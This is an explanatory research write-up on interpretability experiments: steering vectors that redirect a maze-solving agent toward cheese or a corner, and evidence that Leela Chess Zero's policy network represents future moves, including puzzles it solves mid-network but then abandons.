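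The transfer results are harder to reconcile with a general motive. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese lies within about two tiles of its position in the first. When the team subtracted one maze's vector in a second maze, with different walls and colours but cheese on the same square, the mouse ignored the cheese. The same vector had no effect in a third maze, where the cheese was elsewhere. A desire for cheese should transfer wherever the cheese is, so these results fit better with a vector that marks the cheese's location. Some tolerance in position is natural because the channel's cells are wider than the maze's squares.

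### Why adding the cheese vector does so little

If the network already detects the cheese clearly, strengthening the signal may add no new information for the later layers. The median probability of 0.81 left room for an increase in many mazes, so a ceiling on the probabilities doesn't fully explain the lack of effect.

The false cheese signal in channel 55 worked better at +5.5 than near the usual 0.6. This seems to count against the explanation, because a stronger signal shouldn't have helped if 0.6 was already clear enough. The stronger signal probably helped because real cheese produces a signal in many channels at once, while the false cheese has only one, which must be unusually strong to make up for the others.

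A motive could also have an upper limit, beyond which extra input has no effect. The failure of addition is therefore stronger evidence against a motive that can be increased without limit than against motives in general. Addition also doesn't always fail, since Turner found one maze in the n = 6 network where adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking. In the n = 14 network, subtracting the vector made the mouse weakly avoid the cheese in the maze he shows, whereas a mouse that simply couldn't see the cheese should have been indifferent to it. He suggests that the vector was too strong for that network.

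### What the top-right vector carries

The top-right vector comes from opening a path, so adding it may only make the later layers respond as if the path were there, as a reader of Turner's post proposed. The mouse might always favour squares further up and to the right. An apparent path to the extreme corner would then give it a better place to go without changing what it favours.

The same idea explains why subtraction fails. If a maze has no path to the extreme corner, the network has no path signal for subtraction to remove. The next block of the network also begins by replacing negative numbers with zero, which discards part of any signal pushed below its normal level, though some of it can still get through by another connection. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that subtracting a general pull towards the top right should weaken that pull whether or not there is a path.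 The mouse normally has a strong pull that could be weakened, but subtraction didn't weaken it on the 100 mazes.

Unlike the cheese vector, the top-right vector often works in other mazes. It could encode a motive that doesn't depend on the details of a maze, or it could encode a place in the picture, since large mazes have their top-right corners in similar places. When Turner took the vector from a tiny maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. The game pads small mazes with walls and puts them in the middle of the picture, so the tiny maze's corner was near the centre. The vector probably encoded that location, because a desire for the top right would have sent the mouse to the larger maze's own corner. This is a single example, and in another transfer the vector seemed to push the mouse up and then right without bringing it all the way to the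 corner.

The effect also levels off as the vector is scaled up. In the maze that Turner examined most closely, the vector had a minor effect at half strength and a strong one at full strength, but five or ten times full strength added little. At twenty times, the agent's moves stopped making sense. This resembles an on-off switch more than a gradual adjustment, although a motive with an upper limit could look similar.

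The combined edit doesn't help to choose between the two accounts, because both can explain it. The edit could have changed two separate goals, or it could have stopped the network from detecting the cheese while making it detect a new path.

### What counts as a motive?

A commenter on the team's forum post asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the agent's belief rather than its motivation. Grietzer replied that different cheese channels seem to start different computations, each of which promotes cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He described the channels as perceptual gates to those computations.

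Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he means a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a location in the maze, one that tracks the cheese when cheese is present. Under this definition, changing where the network registers cheese counts as changing the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that don't look like motivation, so it is unsurprising to find a mere location signal inside one.

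Under Turner's definition, which is reasonable, a signal for the cheese's position and the fixed later layers that steer towards it together make up a motivation. Editing the signal changes where the mouse is drawn, but it doesn't show that anything in the network sets how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese in general, which the dial account depends on.

The reader also argued that changing the beliefs of a more capable agent with complicated plans would not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour. The reader reserved the word "values" for parts of an agent that would allow reliable control over its behaviour. Turner agreed that retargeting would probably not be practical for such an agent, and said he was more interested in understanding how learned motivations are built.

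### An experiment that could decide

A second reader predicted that subtraction would work at almost any layer up to the one where the network starts to plan. It must work on the input image, because subtracting the cheese's pixels removes the cheese. Turner recalled that only the layer they used had given good results, but he gave no measurements. Even a careful layer-by-layer comparison would not show where planning starts, because subtraction should start to fail wherever the network combines the cheese's position with the mouse's, and a simple rule such as "move towards the cheese" also requires that.

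In a better experiment, researchers would look for a signal that changes the mouse's response to cheese without changing where the network represents it. They could collect pairs of similar mazes in which the mouse takes the cheese in one and ignores it in the other, with cheese spread evenly over the maze so that no location dominates. They would average the difference in activations at a later layer, leaving the eleven cheese-tracking channels untouched, then add and subtract the resulting vector in new mazes. If the network has an adjustable motive for cheese, adding the vector should draw the mouse to cheese anywhere, subtracting it should do the opposite, and neither should affect the mouse's behavior in mazes without cheese. If every vector that works is tied to one location, the perceptual account is right.

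The experiment might not find separate representations of where the cheese is and whether to approach it, because cheese was always worth reaching in training. A network trained on mazes where a coloured light marks the cheese as good or bad would have to represent the two separately. Editing the represented position should then change which square the mouse approaches or avoids, while editing the representation of whether to approach should make the mouse avoid cheese it would otherwise seek.

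*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, offers related evidence from an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key in order, then a gem. In a test maze with all four within reach, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and it still navigated competently. A steering method like that of Mini and colleagues worked much less well.

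The thesis offers a perceptual explanation here too, although this looks like a change of goal because all the objects remained in the picture. Activations in that layer are strongly negative around objects still to be collected and rise towards zero after each collection, so adding the number makes them resemble activations from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. According to the summary, the edit also may not work through the pathway the network normally uses to select a target.

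### Does the network work out a route?

None of these experiments examined whether the maze network computes a route or compares outcomes. The network must do more than move the mouse to the free square nearest the cheese, because that rule would trap the mouse in dead ends, and in training the mouse nearly always reaches the cheese. The network could use the walls in several ways. In a maze without loops, closing off every dead end that doesn't contain the mouse or the cheese leaves only the route between them. Each step depends only on a square and its neighbours, so convolutional layers could carry out at least part of this process. The network could instead have learned a collection of local patterns that usually indicate the right turn.

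The direction channels near the end of the network don't settle this. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* reports that high values in channel 121, which pushes the mouse up, occur only around the mouse's own position. The channel therefore seems to carry only the next move. Other channels could still hold later moves, but no published probe of this network has looked for the later squares of the route. In a forum discussion, one of the team thought a search algorithm was basically ruled out because search is awkward to represent in such an architecture. This is an informed judgement, but no measurement supports it.

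To test whether the network represents a route, researchers could train probes on its activations to pick out the squares on the path to the cheese, compare them with probes trained on the raw image, and edit the network's representation of a later part of the path to see whether the mouse turns there. To test whether the network compares destinations, they would need to find estimates inside it of how good the cheese and the corner are as destinations, then show that changing one estimate changes the mouse's choice at a fork.

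### The four tests applied to the maze agent

| Test | Cheese | Top-right corner |
|---|---|---|
| Can the end state be read from the activations? | Yes, from eleven channels | Not shown |
| Does editing it redirect the mouse to the edited end? | Often, less so far from the usual path | Partly: adding the vector works, subtracting it doesn't |
| Does the network compute and compare consequences? | Not tested | Not tested |
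| Does it settle the choice when tendencies disagree? | In most mazes, depending on where the cheese is | Not shown |

The agent has an outcome target for cheese in a weak sense, because it represents the square where the cheese is and uses that representation to choose moves. This holds even if the representation is purely perceptual, because the later layers turn the position into a destination. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 also bears on the fourth test, since it shows that the cheese signal usually causes the mouse to leave the corner route at a fork.

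The mouse may not be targeting the top-right corner. Its usual drift up and to the right could come from a heuristic that represents no destination, and subtracting the top-right vector left that drift intact.

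## Does the chess network look ahead?

In hard chess puzzles, Leela's network represents the move it would make after the opponent's reply, and its choice of current move depends on that representation. Researchers selected these puzzles because they seemed to require look-ahead, and the evidence is strongest where the player sacrifices a piece. Researchers have not published an equivalent test of whether the maze agent represents the later part of its route.

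### A network that imitates a search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The search tries out moves and replies on a simulated board, while the network suggests which moves to try and estimates who is winning. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without the search. This network processes each position only once, so any looking ahead has to happen inside its 15 layers. A slightly smaller Leela network that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

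The network keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each word or piece of a word. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million parameters, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives about 95 million.

The squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a 64 by 64 grid of weights. With h_i for the activations of square i, the weight that square i gives to information from square j is

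a_ij = softmax_j( (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) / √32 + s_ij ).

W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and s_ij is an adjustment that the network computes from the whole board. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 over all squares j. The head mixes information from the squares in these proportions and sends it to square i. If a_ij is large, square i "attends to" square j.

The network scores a move using only the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe the Leela team's transformer design and argue that it makes activations and attention easier to trace to particular squares. The design also led Jenner and colleagues to their working hypothesis that, since the network scores the current move from that move's squares, it may store future moves on their squares too.

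Leela learned from searches instead of from reward. An earlier Leela network played games against itself, with a tree search choosing each move. At every position in its tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ_b N(b)) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average predicted result of the positions the search has reached through move a, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives to a, and N(a) is the number of visits to a so far. The number c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has rarely tried. The search spends most of its visits on moves that keep looking good.

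The policy network then learns to match each move's share of the search visits, π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b). Training minimises −Σ_a π(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability the network gives move a. If the search spends 900 of 1,000 visits on a knight move, training pushes the network towards giving that move 90%. The value head learns to predict whether the game ended in a win, a draw or a loss.

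Leela's policy was trained to reproduce in one pass the move preferences that a search had reached after many passes. This training rewards internal look-ahead quite directly, so finding look-ahead in Leela is weak evidence that training on reward alone would produce it. But the training target contains only the share of search visits that each move in the current position received. It omits the replies and follow-ups that the search explored, so the network wasn't explicitly trained to represent them.

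### A knight sacrifice

One puzzle illustrates most of the experiments. White has a knight on f4, a rook on d4 and a queen on b3. Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves the knight to g6, giving check. The queen covers g8, so the king can't step aside, and Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn. This opens the h-file, and White moves the rook to h4, which is checkmate.

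The rook could not move to h4 at first because the knight on f4 blocked it. To see the point of the sacrifice, a player has to notice what the rook can do once the knight has moved and the pawn has captured it.

Chess players call the line in which both sides play their best moves the principal variation. The papers count each side's turn as a separate move, so here the knight's move is the first, the pawn's capture is the second, and the rook's checkmate is the third.

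For this puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and used the policy output to convert what remained into move probabilities. From layer 4 to layer 8 (counting from 0), the most probable move is rook to c4, which attacks the black queen and reaches 69% after layer 4. Knight to g6 becomes the most probable move after layer 9 with only 15%, rises to 53% after layer 12, dips, and ends at 71%. In some other puzzles, the winning move becomes the most probable midway through the network, but another move then overtakes it.

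The network at first gives the highest probability to a simple attacking move. The correct move, a sacrifice, gains most of its probability in the last third of the layers.

### Choosing puzzles and altering boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. To find puzzles that a simple heuristic would probably get wrong, they discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, since there is no reason to look for the winning line inside a network that misses it.

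They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, which mostly leaves puzzles with an obvious reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Later papers that reuse the method give stricter thresholds, 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply.

This selection limits what we can conclude from the results about ordinary play. Leela may handle most positions with heuristics alone, and Jenner and colleagues do not argue otherwise. But the filter used only the two networks' move probabilities, not internal measurements, so it did not directly select for the patterns the team later found inside Leela.

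More importantly, the filter has the side effect of favoring puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. Sacrifices are probably especially hard for the small network, so puzzles that contain them pass the filter more often.

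For activation patching, each puzzle also needs an altered board. The team generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate if it met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
- The small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
- Leela does not rate the altered position much better for the player, which would suggest that a new and stronger move had appeared.

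From the remaining candidates, they took the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered board differs at h6, between h4 and the black king, where any piece blocks the rook's check. The sacrifice then just loses a knight, but the small network's move probabilities hardly change.

### The square of a move not yet played

The team patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at one layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell.

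In the knight puzzle, patching has the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. The early and late effects are unsurprising, because the input boards differ only at h6 and Leela computes the score for the knight's move partly from g6.

In the middle layers, Leela's choice of the knight move depends heavily on the activations at h4, even though that square is empty on both boards and no piece moves there on the present turn. This makes sense if the network computes at h4 what a rook there would achieve, because a piece on h6 matters only by blocking that rook.

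The pattern holds across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also patched each of the other squares separately, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands. The largest effect among these squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it compares one square, chosen in advance, with whichever of about 60 others had the largest effect.

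The team fine-tuned Leela to ignore earlier positions in the game, because altering a whole game history consistently would have been difficult. The fine-tuning could have changed the mechanism under study. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original network and real game histories, on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, and found similar patterns.

The many sacrifices in the puzzle set affect the result. Jenner and colleagues split the puzzles and found that the effects were generally much stronger when the first two moves land on the same square. In the other puzzles, patching the third move's square had a smaller but still outsized effect. The averages for the whole set therefore mostly reflect how Leela handles sacrifices.

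### From h4 back to g6

Information at h4 can affect the knight's move only if it reaches one of the squares from which Leela reads that move. To find the route, the team patched the outputs of all 360 attention heads, one at a time. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a far larger average effect than patching any other head.

In this head, the square where the first move lands often attends to the square where the third move lands. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this is the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights. In the knight puzzle, the head would carry information from h4 to g6. The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, though this happens within a single pass through the network.

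The researchers tested the link by setting that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights that Leela computes for each position. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

But in most puzzles the loss was smaller than 1.5, so the network must often have other routes or not need this one. The link also seems to be specific to sacrifices. When the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one from the third move's square. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar flow from h4 to g6 for the same knight puzzle in a newer Leela network.

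#### Working out what the rook would do

L12H12 can only pass on what earlier layers have computed. The team suspected that a group of heads they call piece-movement heads does part of that computation. In these heads, each square attends mainly to the squares that a particular piece could reach from it. The team looked at attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

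A rook head could help work out what a rook on h4 would attack, even before a rook is there. To test this, the team stopped the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information out of the square where that piece will land. In the knight puzzle, this would mean stopping the rook heads from carrying information out of h4. The team left open the connection back to d4, where the rook starts, so the network could still register the rook's move and would lose only information about its consequences.

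The knight puzzle only illustrates the procedure, because its line ends with the third move. The team took their measurements on puzzles with longer lines, where the third move has consequences still to work out. In 60% of these, the intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking information from a random square had little effect.

These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. The comparison with other pieces is especially useful because it suggests that the network relies on information about what this particular piece would do after the move. Besides look-ahead, the heads probably also do simpler work, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other.

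The intervention removes far more attention weights than the L12H12 experiment does. For a rook move, it blocks the weights between one sending square and 63 receiving squares in each of 29 heads, or about 1,800 in total. Its larger effect therefore doesn't show that any single piece-movement head matters more than L12H12.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the activations at h4 matter, but not whether they identify the rook's move. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the square t₁ where the first move lands, which Leela's output supplies, and predicts the square t₃ where the third move lands:

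Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c ).

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations for square y, U and V are learned matrices that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe scores every square by how well its 32 numbers match those of t₁. In the knight puzzle, t₁ is g6, and the probe succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the starting square of the piece that moves to t₃. In this puzzle, that square is d4.

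The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the landing square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for random weights. Sandmann and colleagues reached 90% with the original network.

The probe can be this accurate only because of how the puzzles were selected. Each has a forced line that Leela plays correctly, so the probe has a definite third move to predict. No probe could do as well in an ordinary position, where the opponent has several reasonable replies.

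The random network is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A network that had learned to represent only the current position, including which squares each piece attacks, might also let a probe exceed 15% accuracy. But the probe compares only two squares at a time and can't work through a sequence of moves, so it is unlikely to have solved the puzzles itself. Together, the probe and patching results are good evidence that Leela represents the third move and uses that representation.

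### Where is the opponent's reply?

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect from patching the square where the opponent's reply lands. A player who looks ahead along a line should also represent that reply, since the rook's mate depends on the pawn's capture. The knight puzzle can't test this, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6, but the effect was missing in puzzles where the two squares differ.

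The team offers two explanations. The opponent's best reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network doesn't have to do much to find it. Or hiding that reply may leave the first move looking just as good, in which case its log odds wouldn't fall.

Another possible reason is that patching can reveal only information that differs between the two boards. With a piece on h6, Black can still answer the knight's check by taking on g6. If Leela stores this reply the same way on both boards, swapping one copy for the other changes nothing, however much Leela relies on it. A better test would use an altered board that changes Black's reply.

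In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) trained probes on five-move puzzles in which every move lands on a different square. The probes located both sides' moves with high accuracy, though they were less accurate on the opponent's second reply than on the player's next move. Probes on a random network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones, so part of the accuracy on the opponent's first reply may come from the visible position.

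The opponent's reply is therefore present in Leela's activations, but its causal role is unproven. The experiments link the player's own moves directly to each other and skip the reply between them, so the account of Leela's look-ahead is incomplete.

### Longer lines

To study longer lines, Cruz first sorted the puzzles by where their moves land. Each move gets a digit for its landing square, and each new square gets the next digit. The knight puzzle is a 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third on another. A puzzle whose three moves all land on different squares is a 123. Patterns that can apply to different parts of a line use letters for the squares instead, so AAC can describe moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5.

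Sorting the puzzles this way showed that the effect of patching a future move's square depends on the two moves before it.

| Pattern of three moves | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last square | Example for the fifth move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong | 11223 |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | 11234 |
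| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak | 11233 |

The third and fifth moves follow the same order. For the seventh move, the difference between AAC and ABC largely disappears. Cruz infers that the network applies similar mechanisms at different depths, rather than separate learned rules for the third and fifth moves. The effect for ACC may be weak because capturing the piece that has just moved often needs little foresight.

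The evidence of look-ahead weakens for later moves. For the seventh move, which is the player's third turn after the present one, Cruz used about 2,200 puzzles and a looser filter, because long puzzles are scarce. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe located the square only slightly better than on a random network. This seems to be about as far as the network looks ahead.

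#### Different heads for different positions

L12H12 also carries information from later moves. In 11223 puzzles, it links the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. Its influence is greatest when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in five-move puzzles that don't end in mate, where it links the third move's square to the first's. L13H3 has a similar but weaker effect for some patterns.

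Patching any single head had little effect in 122 and 123 puzzles. Either many heads contribute in these puzzles or the network relies less on look-ahead. Some longer patterns also break the rule in the table. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the rule predicts that L12H12 mainly carries information from the fifth move's square, but it mostly carries information from the third.

Leela therefore seems to have several overlapping mechanisms rather than one general routine that it runs on every position. Which mechanisms matter depends on whether the line involves a sacrifice, whether it ends in mate and how long it is.

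### Two lines at once

The evidence so far concerns a single line of play, whereas search compares several. To look for such comparison, Cruz needed positions in which Leela rates two moves about equally.

To qualify, a puzzle needed two possible first moves to which Leela gave a probability of at least 30% each, and every later move along either line needed at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the principal variation. The two first moves had to land on different squares, and so did the two third moves. The principal variation could not end in mate, because mates seem to trigger separate mechanisms. Of just over four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. The altered boards also had to weaken both first moves.

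Patching the square where the alternative line's first move lands made Leela more likely to play the main line's first move, and vice versa. Patching the square where the alternative line's third move lands often had the same effect. Leela's preference between the two first moves therefore depends partly on what could follow each of them.

The result supports Cruz's conclusion that the network considers several lines, but it doesn't show that the network compares them before the output. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. Suppose only two moves matter and their scores are equal, giving each 50%. If patching lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises to 73%, although nothing about line A has changed.

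The results therefore fit a network that processes each line separately, scores each first move and selects between them through the softmax at the output. In the two-line puzzles, L12H12 links the third and first moves within each line but not across lines. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer network, where the internal features that most influence the two leading moves overlap by only about 7%.

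Evaluating options separately and then choosing one could still count as a simple form of search, but we lack evidence that the scores reflect predicted outcomes. Patching B's third move lowers the score of B's first move, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network estimated how good the resulting position would be or just recognised a promising sequence.

The samples are also small. The four groups of puzzles that Cruz plots contain between 36 and 111 each, and the third-move effect varies between groups. In many of the puzzles, the two first moves were not very close in probability. Cruz also constructed positions in which two different first moves both force mate, because the Lichess collection had none. Leela sometimes chose neither mate in these positions. L12H12 did link squares from different lines in them, so the separation isn't absolute.

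### Look-ahead or pattern matching?

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In the knight puzzle, for example, the knight sacrifice opens a file for a rook. This is a familiar kind of mate, and Leela trained on a vast number of positions. It could have learned a template that responds to a cornered king, a queen covering its escape square and a rook that can reach the open file. Such a template might mark both g6 and h4. Patching h4 would then disrupt the template, and a probe could read h4 from it, even if the network never computed what follows from the knight's move.

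The piece-movement heads are the best evidence against a purely template-based mechanism. They follow the movement rules of individual pieces, which apply in any position, and Leela's choice depends on the heads for the piece that will make the third move. The similar results at different depths also favour a reusable mechanism. But the dependence on sacrifices and mates is what we would expect from a collection of learned patterns.

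Look-ahead and pattern recognition may not be fully separate. If the network recognises a pattern, represents the rook's future move as part of it and uses this to choose the knight's move, then it meets the definition of look-ahead. The open question is how general this ability is. A network that calculates should handle unfamiliar combinations of pieces, while one that relies on templates should fail on positions unlike any in its training. Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

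These experiments don't yet show that the network represents a target outcome, because they identify future moves, not an end state. L12H12's greater role in mating lines suggests that the network processes mate differently from other outcomes. But neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz isolated a representation of mate and edited it to test whether Leela then plays for mate.

Most of the edits also only remove information and make the correct move less likely, without redirecting Leela towards a different goal. The edits in the two-line puzzles come closest to redirecting it, but even there the patch helps one move by weakening its rival.

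Reversing the original patching experiment would be more informative. A researcher would run Leela on the altered board, where a piece on h6 blocks the mate, and copy in only the h4 activations from the original board. If Leela then sacrificed the knight, this would show that those activations are enough to produce the sacrifice even when the mate is blocked.

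## Why does the chess network sometimes find the winning move and play another?

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's network favours the winning move partway through its layers but then plays a different one. They tested several explanations. Look-ahead works in these positions too, but a preference for quieter, safer-looking moves seems to outweigh it near the end of the network. The results are relevant to goals as well as planning because they separate the network's choice of move from its estimate of who will win.

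### Reading a move from every layer

The layer-by-layer probabilities for the knight puzzle came from the logit lens, a method that passes the activations after a chosen layer directly to the network's output stage.

This is easy in most recent transformers, where each layer adds its result to a running total and otherwise leaves the total alone. Leela's network also rescales the total after every addition. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. With h for the activations that enter the layer,

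h′ = N(c·h + attention(h))

h″ = N(c·h′ + feedforward(h′)).

N normalizes the activations to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The constant c is about 2.34. The output stage works on activations that have gone through all these rescalings, so a researcher can't skip them.

Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward outputs to zero in every layer after the chosen one, but kept the rescaling. They also left out the learned shifts in those layers; keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Other versions of the lens train a small decoder to reproduce the final output from each layer, which would tend to hide the disagreements between middle and final layers that matter here.

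The team tested how well the readings play chess by holding a tournament in which each player took its moves from a different layer. Moves read from the input, before the first layer, had an Elo rating (the standard scale of chess strength) of 351. The rating was 993 after layer 5 and only 1,082 after layer 10, then rose to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The last layer improves overall play by about 600 points, even if it leads to worse moves in some puzzles.

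However, the output stage learned to read only the final activations. A reading from layer 6 is the researchers' interpretation of an unfinished computation, not a move that the network chose and later changed.

### Solutions that disappear

In a forgotten puzzle, the correct move is the most probable one after some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. This move has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output. The network moves its queen to c8 instead, which leaves Black the equivalent of nearly five pawns behind, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

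To collect such puzzles, the team used the same kind of filters as in the earlier look-ahead experiments and also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. About half of those checkmates are mates in two. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network chooses a quiet move instead of the solution.

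The 87.3% is weak evidence about why the network forgets, because the filters already favour sacrifices. A more informative comparison uses 10,000 less heavily filtered puzzles, where 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones. The paper's percentages imply that the network forgets about 450 of these 10,000, or roughly two in five of those it gets wrong. Other Leela networks of different sizes also forget puzzles.

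"Forgotten" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. The lens takes a reading at the input and after each of the 14 layers before the last, so one of these 15 readings could favour the correct move by chance. Early layers also favour captures, which make up 77.9% of the solutions. In the f1 puzzle, the winning capture already leads with 46% after the first layer, before the heads known to support look-ahead have run. A separate test is needed to tell whether the network computed the solution or only favoured the move because of superficial features.

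### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The network's final output still gives the correct move some probability, so they could measure how much of that probability depends on look-ahead.

Patching again had an unusually large effect at the square where the third move lands. Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the two squares lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing it has a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together in 61.6% of the puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, it lowers the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

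On the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. Patching and ablation had somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles too. The team attributes this to the correct move's low starting probability, which has less room to fall. This is plausible, because hardly any legal move ends up below 0.15% in the examples the paper prints in full. A slightly weaker look-ahead signal could also contribute.

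These results show that look-ahead is present, but a simple preference for captures could still have made the network rank the correct move first. The team therefore tested 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the one weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the team removed the head's other weights instead. Removing the corresponding weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds because information can take other routes. The network therefore reached the solution by looking ahead in a substantial share of the puzzles, though simpler preferences could explain the rest.

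The reversal happens very late. The correct move leads in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of the last layer. In all the puzzles where it still leads at that point, the final feed-forward step then puts another move ahead of it. That step handles each square separately, so it can only reweigh what earlier steps have stored on each square.

### Steering against caution

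The quiet replacements suggested that the network has a learned preference for safety. To measure this, the team used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine. Each term scores one aspect of a position, such as the safety of a king. Let Δc(m) be the change in term c when the player makes move m, and let π_ℓ(m) be the probability read from layer ℓ. The layer's preference for c is the expected change,

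Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc(m).

A layer's preference for king safety is the average change in safety across possible moves, weighted by the probability the layer gives each move. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves the king's safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 20, its preference is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. In 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured exposing the opponent's king and making threats, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

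That trend is only a correlation, so the team steered the network against it. For each term and layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final preference for that term. They averaged it over all squares and 10,000 game positions, scaled it to a vector v of length 1, and edited every square in the same way:

h′ = h + α · n · v,

where n is the average length of a square's activation vector at that layer. A negative α weakens the preference.

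Intervening at layer 13 to weaken the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with the strength α chosen on one half of the 10,000 puzzles and tested on the other. Random directions did much worse. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large forgotten set, which was not used to choose the setting.

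#### How far this explains the error

The experiment shows that the solution is usually still recoverable at layer 13, and that weakening a preference related to threats often restores it. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king also recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the probabilities stayed close to their usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer, which suggests that the steering acts on the late reversal.

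It is less clear that the preference concerns safety as such. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a vector that promoted such moves would also recover many of these puzzles. Stockfish terms that better separate these types of move from others do tend to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures of success. But all four safety-related terms steer better than this relationship predicts, though the term for the player's own king safety does so only slightly.

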